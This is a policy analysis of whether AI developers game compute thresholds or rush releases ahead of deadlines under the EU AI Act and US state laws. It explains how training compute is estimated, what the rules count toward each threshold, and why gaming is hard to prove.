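# Threshold gaming and pre-deadline acceleration under compute-based and dated AI rules

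## Compute thresholds, dated rules and how developers might respond

Several laws in the European Union and the United States apply only to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, and only from a stated date. Developers might respond with threshold gaming, which means training a slightly smaller model to stay under the compute threshold and avoid some duties. They might also respond with pre-deadline acceleration, which means releasing a model before the date instead of slightly after it. Under some of these laws, an earlier release could reduce a developer's duties or give it more time to meet them. It is hard to establish whether anyone does either, because developers also make smaller models and hurry releases for reasons unrelated to law.

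### Training compute

These models are large sets of numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. After each batch of predictions during training, a program adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions slightly better. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of this arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, whereas chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second.

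For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. Producing a prediction for one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters and is rougher. It also leaves out any training after the main run.

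The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 33,000 chip-weeks to train, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

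Before training starts, a developer chooses at least a rough model size, quantity of data, number of chips and number of weeks, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will use. A model with 70 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion training tokens and 10^26 at about 240 trillion. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, and a developer that wanted to stay under a fixed threshold would fall further behind its rivals each year.

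### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care whether a model could do serious harm, but nobody can measure that directly before the model exists, so training compute serves as a stand-in. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts, and better prediction tends to bring wider capabilities. Developers can also calculate compute easily and estimate it before training begins. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can in principle check the figure without seeing trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and risk estimates track danger more closely, but those are much harder to carry out and mostly can't be done until there is a model to test.

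A compute threshold is meant to select models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter. They say crossing it should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should determine what precautions a developer must take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-authored, recommends using the threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. Such a filter will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

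Heim and Koessler also count resistance to circumvention among the merits of compute, because a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. If compute and risk were that closely linked, threshold gaming would be a minor worry, since the developer would have avoided the rule by doing roughly what the legislator hoped for.

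The link between the compute used in the main training run and capability is not very tight. The same paper reports that improvements made after that run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A year later, Erben and colleagues judged that the link had weakened further, as developers turned to letting models reason for longer when answering and to training them on data produced by other models. They said they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier. A developer can therefore now limit the compute of its main run and give up less capability than the original argument assumed, although how much of the later work goes uncounted depends on each law's rules.

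As algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute each year. Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention, which seems right, but it means that models with the same capability will eventually fall below a fixed compute threshold even if no developer is trying to avoid it.

### The main rules

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", which can be treated here as the same unit as FLOP.

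| Rule | Compute threshold | Other triggers | Compliance date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models | 10^23 FLOP, an indicative figure from Commission guidelines | Wide range of tasks; placing on the EU market | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before that | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, a rebuttable presumption | Commission may designate other models | As above | As above |
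| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Planned or ongoing development was enough | Signed October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; some connection to New York | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
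| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; some connection to Illinois | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in effect |

The lower European threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. It comes from guidelines that interpret the Act and do not bind courts. The higher threshold is in the Act itself. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The dates in the table come from the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and depend on when a provider places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU.

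Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first American rule to use a compute threshold for AI models. A company had to tell the federal government about any ongoing or planned development of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report under a separate threshold. The order did not require anyone to ask permission or to wait. Because the duties for models began at the planning stage, a company would have gained nothing by releasing a model early. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but all three state laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

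**California SB 53.** Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, based on the compute the developer "has used, or intends to use". Like the executive order, the law therefore applies to developers before they release anything.

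Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

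Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue above $500 million therefore takes on a whole set of enforceable duties when it crosses the compute threshold, while a smaller company takes on only the lighter tier, without those penalties.

The threshold may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The recommendations go to the legislature and don't change the law by themselves.

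**New York's RAISE Act.** The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records. The amending bill, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it, takes over most of California's definitions and duties, with some differences:

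- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days.
- The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.
- Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of those that have filed.
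- Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Operating without a current disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day.

The office can also write further reporting rules of its own.

**Illinois SB 315.** Governor Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. The thresholds match those of the other two states, and the reporting deadlines and penalties match New York's. Illinois adds an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The duty to publish a safety framework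 also starts on 1 January 2028, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the same date for the transparency reports. The disclosure statement is due from January 2027 and must be renewed every year.

New York's and Illinois's laws start within weeks, but they add less for the largest developers than they appear to in the table. Latham & Watkins expects that a company already prepared to comply with California's and New York's laws can meet most of Illinois's requirements, apart from the audit, with modest adjustments.

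Federal action could still weaken all three laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House and the Federal Trade Commission have since put forward a legislative framework and a draft policy statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

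### Two behaviours and their neighbours

Threshold gaming means choosing a model's training compute, or how it is counted, to stay below a threshold. Laws apply their thresholds to counted compute, the part of the computation behind a model that a given law includes. A developer might therefore leave the total unchanged but arrange the work so that less of it counts. Pre-deadline acceleration means moving training or release earlier so that it happens before a rule applies. The relevant day is usually the compliance date, when a duty begins, though some developers may care more about the enforcement date, when an authority gains the power to fine them.

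Both behaviours are lawful if the developer has read the rule correctly. Four other responses can look much like them from outside.

Ordinary commercial choice is the most common of these. Small models are cheaper to run and respond faster, and a company with a flagship model normally sells several smaller ones too. Budgets, chip supply and the amount of good data available limit the size of a training run. Companies time releases around rivals' launches, conferences and sales cycles.

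A developer can also withhold a model from a jurisdiction that has a rule, and train and release it elsewhere as it likes. This would show up as a missing or late release in that jurisdiction, which is nearly the opposite of acceleration. Withholding seems an expensive response to the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect means every major developer in the world. New York's law would also cover a model developed in the state even if nobody there could use it. Still, Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the head of a technology trade group warned at a panel in Washington on 1 December that conflicting state rules might lead some services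 to leave states where compliance is too hard. He was talking mainly about smaller businesses, and about state AI rules in general.

Non-compliance is legally distinct from threshold gaming, but outsiders sometimes can't tell them apart. If one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and never notifies the Commission, while another stops at 9 × 10^24 and has no systemic-risk notification to make, an outsider sees a capable model and no filing in both cases unless the developers publish their training compute. The legal distinction may also be unclear until a regulator or a court rules. A developer that excludes some computation from its count is gaming the threshold if the law leaves open whether to include it, and in breach if the law requires including it.

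Developers can also lobby to change the rule instead of changing their models. New York's original RAISE bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of compute cost, above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and would have taken effect 90 days after signature, in March 2026. The amendment introduced California's revenue test and moved the date to January 2027, which gave every covered developer more than nine extra months without having to rush a release. It is less clear how far companies brought about these changes. The bill's Senate sponsor claimed victory "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), but this is a politician's press release about his opponents. Governments also lobby one another. A Utah bill with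 the same compute and revenue tests died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What would prove gaming

The definitions turn on purpose, and purpose is a matter of what would have happened otherwise. Write T for a threshold and d for a compliance date. Let C be the counted compute of a developer's model and t its release date, and let C₀ and t₀ be what the developer would have chosen had the rule not existed. Then:

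- threshold gaming means that C ≤ T < C₀
- pre-deadline acceleration of a release means that t < d ≤ t₀

Proving gaming requires showing that the developer would have chosen differently without the rule. Outsiders can usually see the date, t, and can sometimes estimate the compute, C, with a wide margin of error. They never observe C₀ and t₀, the compute and date the developer would have chosen without the rule, and have to infer them.

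This is why a model that falls below a threshold proves little about its developer's motives. The model in the worked example used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 37% less than the European systemic-risk threshold, and its developer could have arrived at that figure for different reasons. It may have wanted to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and reduced the training run on the advice of lawyers. It may equally have run out of good data at 15 trillion tokens, or chosen 70 billion parameters because a model of that size suits its customers' hardware.

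Releases before a date are, if anything, weaker evidence, because developers release so often. A developer that releases a model every sixty days has a 50% chance of releasing one in the thirty days before a given date. Among five such developers with unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one will is about 97%, so a model will nearly always appear just before a deadline even if no one is trying to beat it.

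Better evidence would have to bear on C₀ or t₀. A planning document might show that a company scaled down a larger run because of the rule, or a developer might bring forward a release date it had already announced and give the deadline as its reason. Without such evidence, researchers can compare developers that a rule covers with similar ones that it does not, or look for an unusual cluster of models just under a compute threshold. Either approach could show that some developers responded, but not which ones.

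A developer accelerates a release only if it would have released the model later without the deadline. This test is stricter than everyday talk about gaming because motives are often mixed. A product team may be glad to release a model before a deadline, and may even say so in an email, but still have released it on the same day anyway. Developers may also respond long before a rule takes effect. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, about twenty months before its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a developer could have adjusted its plans at any point in between. Comparing behaviour just before and just after August 2025 would miss a decision that a company made in 2024.

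## What counts as training compute under the rules

Each law counts only part of the computation used to develop a model, so two equally capable models that cost the same to build can have different counted compute. The European rules are more detailed than California's. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold, and guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 add further counting rules.

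### Article 51

Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model can become a "model with systemic risk" in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide, using criteria in an annex, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute is used only as evidence of high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

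The company that places the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, can contest this presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure. When the provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the case should be easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have removed the risk. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission tells the provider it has accepted that the model poses no systemic risk.

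The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level of capability that can change over time. As the leading models improve, a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP falls further behind, so its provider has a better chance of rebutting the presumption. This should make crossing the threshold gradually less burdensome for developers that are not at the frontier.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its *General FAQ* explains that this power exists for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The power makes staying under the threshold less valuable, probably most of all for developers whose models are nearly as good as the leading ones despite a lower compute count. Those developers gain the most from threshold gaming, but the Commission also has the most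 reason to designate their models.

Providers still benefit from staying under the threshold, because the Commission then has to make the case for designation and the duties begin only when it informs the provider of its decision. For a model above the threshold, the duties apply as soon as it meets the condition. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, with duties running from that earlier date, and may fine the provider.

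Suppose the extra duties cost the same amount each month and a model is on sale for 18 months. A developer that crosses the threshold pays for all 18 months. If a developer that stays below it has a one-in-four chance of being designated after six months, it can expect to pay for three months, a quarter of the remaining 12. Even if designation at six months were certain, the developer would avoid a third of the cost by staying below the threshold.

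Under a literal reading of Article 51, a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities whatever its compute, and the Commission's guidelines apply the duties from the moment a model has them. But when the Commission published the guidelines, it had yet to specify how to measure such capabilities. Until it does, a provider must notify the Commission only when its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when it substantially modifies a model that already has systemic risk. A provider below the threshold therefore doesn't have to notify, even if its model matches the most advanced ones.

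### The Commission's counting rules

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. A notification may therefore be due before training is complete. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

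If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, because its own later work on the model adds to the same total. A provider that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and later uses 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and has to notify, although pre-training alone was 20% below the threshold.

As a general rule, the Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines applies this rule to particular kinds of work.

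| Work behind the model | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
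| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and other diagnostic work | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Synthetic data is training material that models generate. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

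Excluding the teacher's training can make a large difference. By the usual formula, training a teacher with 300 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens uses 2.7 × 10^24, and only this run is certain to count toward the student's total. If the teacher also processes all 15 trillion tokens to produce the signals that the student imitates, that takes another 9 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Counting this processing would bring the student's total to 1.17 × 10^25. The rule on private synthetic data clearly covers the processing if the teacher writes text. Its coverage is less clear if the teacher only supplies probabilities for the next token, although the general rule seems broad enough to include that too.

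Lawyers may also disagree about whether a distilled model is a separate model. The Commission generally treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation when explaining why the boundaries between models are hard to draw. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal blog post, concludes that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did. If the same reasoning holds at the 10^25 threshold, a provider's own distilled models would have the same status as the larger models they came from, and the exclusion in the annex would matter mainly for models distilled from other companies' models.

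The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions, and reporting a figure they do not believe would be a breach. But a provider near the threshold may have several defensible sets of assumptions, and outsiders could hardly tell whether it chose one because it gave the lowest total.

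A developer could also try to hide a large run by spreading it across small computing clusters, but the law counts that compute, so concealing it would be non-compliance.

The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets the Commission's indicator if its training compute exceeds that threshold and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For this purpose, providers count only compute that directly updates parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters trained on a lot of data, and the Act's recitals associate that size with general-purpose ability. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions.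 The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

A developer has little to gain by stopping just under 10^23 FLOP, because the threshold is only an indicator and a model's actual capabilities determine whether it is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it competently handles a wide range of tasks. Training compute also doesn't closely track parameter count. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and is below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters and is above it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used about eleven times as much data.

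### When one company modifies another's model

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission made this threshold relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

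Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit for modifying it is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training all its parameters on another 5 trillion tokens would reach that limit. If the modifying company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one without.

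| Original model | Original training compute | Limit if the modifier knows the figure | Limit if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the first row, missing information lowers the limit by a factor of 63, from 5 trillion extra tokens to about 80 billion. Companies that modify models therefore have a reason to want the original developers to publish their training compute, or at least the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it.

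A company whose modification of an ordinary general-purpose model passes the limit has to document only the modification and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including notification. The Commission expects few modifications to pass the limit at present, and says the rule is mainly meant for future ones.

The one-third rule can leave it unclear who has to notify when a modified model passes the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicator, and the first company did not do the extra training. The Commission could still designate the model, and the more lenient treatment does not apply to a company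 acting on the original provider's behalf. If the second company had added 4 × 10^24 instead, it would have become a provider and would probably have had to count the whole 1.3 × 10^25, because the annex includes the training behind any weights a provider starts from.

### Gaining capability without adding much to the count

Developers can improve a model in several ways that add less to its counted compute than a larger pre-training run would. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how much training compute these methods save. They based the estimates on other researchers' experiments and warn that most of these were not designed to measure the savings.

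The paper estimates that distillation can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. The evidence for this figure is mixed. Some of it compares the sizes of teacher and student models. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, an early language model. But a smaller student does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train, and it may not perform as well as its teacher. The paper's most direct comparison is between distilled models and similar models trained without a teacher. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. That seems a better guide to what a developer could expect than the factor of ten, though it comes from only one set of experiments.

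Developers can save compute by reusing earlier models in other ways. In reinforcement-learning experiments, an agent that learned from trained agents matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In other work, reusing earlier agents cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of two to five when the aim was to surpass it. A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters, which saved between 20% and 76% of compute in the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, many of them on small models such as BERT and GPT-2. Under the European rules, a provider that builds on earlier weights has to count the compute used to train them, which limits how much reuse can lower the total. Any remaining reduction reflects a real gain in efficiency, as it would with a better algorithm.

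Post-training, the work developers do on a model after the main training run, now seems to matter more than Pistillo and Villalobos assumed. They proposed that the American rule should count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, reasoning that ordinary fine-tuning is usually far smaller and rarely adds general capabilities. They based the threshold on a published scaling law, using it to calculate that 14.4% more compute would reduce a model's prediction error by 2%, which they considered the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise.

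Later in 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind published an article that gives stronger examples. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The article estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

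OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or disclosed how much compute it needed, so the figures are informed guesses. The tested version of o1 also used more compute on each answer, so comparing it with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of the training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example because the same model was tested before and after reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

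European providers must count all of this post-training toward the threshold, but it raises capability far more than the added compute would suggest. The article reports that developers have been increasing compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training comes to dominate, the total will include much more of what makes models capable, but a FLOP of reasoning training will still count the same as a FLOP of pre-training.

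The compute used to generate synthetic data also mostly counts. Generating it took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which the article calls an extreme case. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models, although the quality of their scores affects how much a model learns from reinforcement learning.

The compute a deployed model uses to answer requests, called inference compute, does not count as training compute. A developer can use more of it by having the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace roughly a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They rely on an earlier Epoch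 AI analysis and on experiments in which models attempted the same problem repeatedly. In one mathematics test, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute.

These conversions are rough, and the paper's worked example gives an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three factors of ten when it is four. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answers, for example by running tests on code, so the estimates for mathematics and coding may not apply to other work. Tools such as web search or a programming environment can also improve results without further training.

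Using these methods is not by itself evidence of threshold gaming, because developers have strong commercial reasons to use them. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example needs about a tenth as much computation per token as its teacher, so it is cheaper to run and usually faster. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give this as the reason developers distil models, and cite as an example the smaller versions of Meta's Llama 4, which learned from a larger model, Behemoth. Even without thresholds, a developer would prefer reasoning training to more pre-training if it improved the model more for the same money.

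Inference is a partial exception, because using more compute per request raises the cost of every answer for as long as the model is in use. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this could make it an uneconomic way to stay under a threshold. Developers use extra inference compute when customers will pay for better answers. A developer that used it only to avoid the systemic-risk duties would save money only if those duties cost more than the additional chips, which seems unlikely for a widely used model.

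### Critics and defenders of the threshold

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2024 that the European threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, objected the same year that compute thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, who quote both, share the concern but want to fix the thresholds, for example by lowering them for distilled models.

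Wachter's objection about incentives and Hooker's about measurement strengthen each other, because the more a developer can improve a model without adding to its counted compute, the less it loses by staying under the threshold. Neither objection shows that developers have stayed under the threshold this way.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute is only a first filter, and Erben and colleagues broadly agree in their study for the Joint Research Centre. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers also think compute can still identify the models that deserve scrutiny, since the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest spending. They add that the filter will work less well if the compute that regulators count becomes a smaller share of what makes models capable.

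This defence fits the AI Act only in part. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold leads to tests, and the results determine what else the developer must do. Under Article 51, crossing it brings the full set of systemic-risk duties at once, and the provider must then persuade the Commission to lift them. Developers therefore have more reason to avoid such a threshold than one that only triggers an evaluation. The Commission can correct some of the filter's misses by designating capable models below the threshold, but only if it learns about them, and their developers have no duty to notify it.

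### Whether to raise the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the risks of advanced AI, was among the experts who favoured revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

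France and Germany are trying to change the rule on behalf of companies that might otherwise have a reason to keep their models under the threshold. The case for an update does not depend on their motive. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, already the upper end of the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues thought the threshold should identify.

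In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether the criteria would still appear in 2026.

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the compute threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July, but it did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It is unclear whether the Commission has decided anything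 about the threshold since April.

A company planning a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP may lobby or wait before considering a smaller one, because the Commission might raise the threshold and free it from the systemic-risk duties. A higher threshold would also leave more capable models below it, including those that owe much of their ability to distillation or reasoning training. The Commission would then depend more on its power to designate individual models as posing systemic risk.

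## Which EU duties bind which model, and from when

Under the AI Act, a provider's duties depend partly on training compute, but their start date depends on when the provider first placed the model on the EU market. A provider that releases a general-purpose model on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from release, while Article 111(3) gives providers of models released before that date until 2 August 2027. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

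### The duties and the fines

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list the duties at each level. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and don't charge for it have fewer duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
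| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
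| Report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

An open-source developer therefore takes on more new duties at 10^25 FLOP than a closed-model developer does, because it must also meet the three duties it was exempt from.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce risks or recall the model. For a company that depends on one successful model, a recall could cost more than the fine.

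Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission may reduce fines for companies that have followed the code, and it expects to ask more questions of those that have not signed it. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) notes that the code's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

### Why only the 2025 date rewarded an early release

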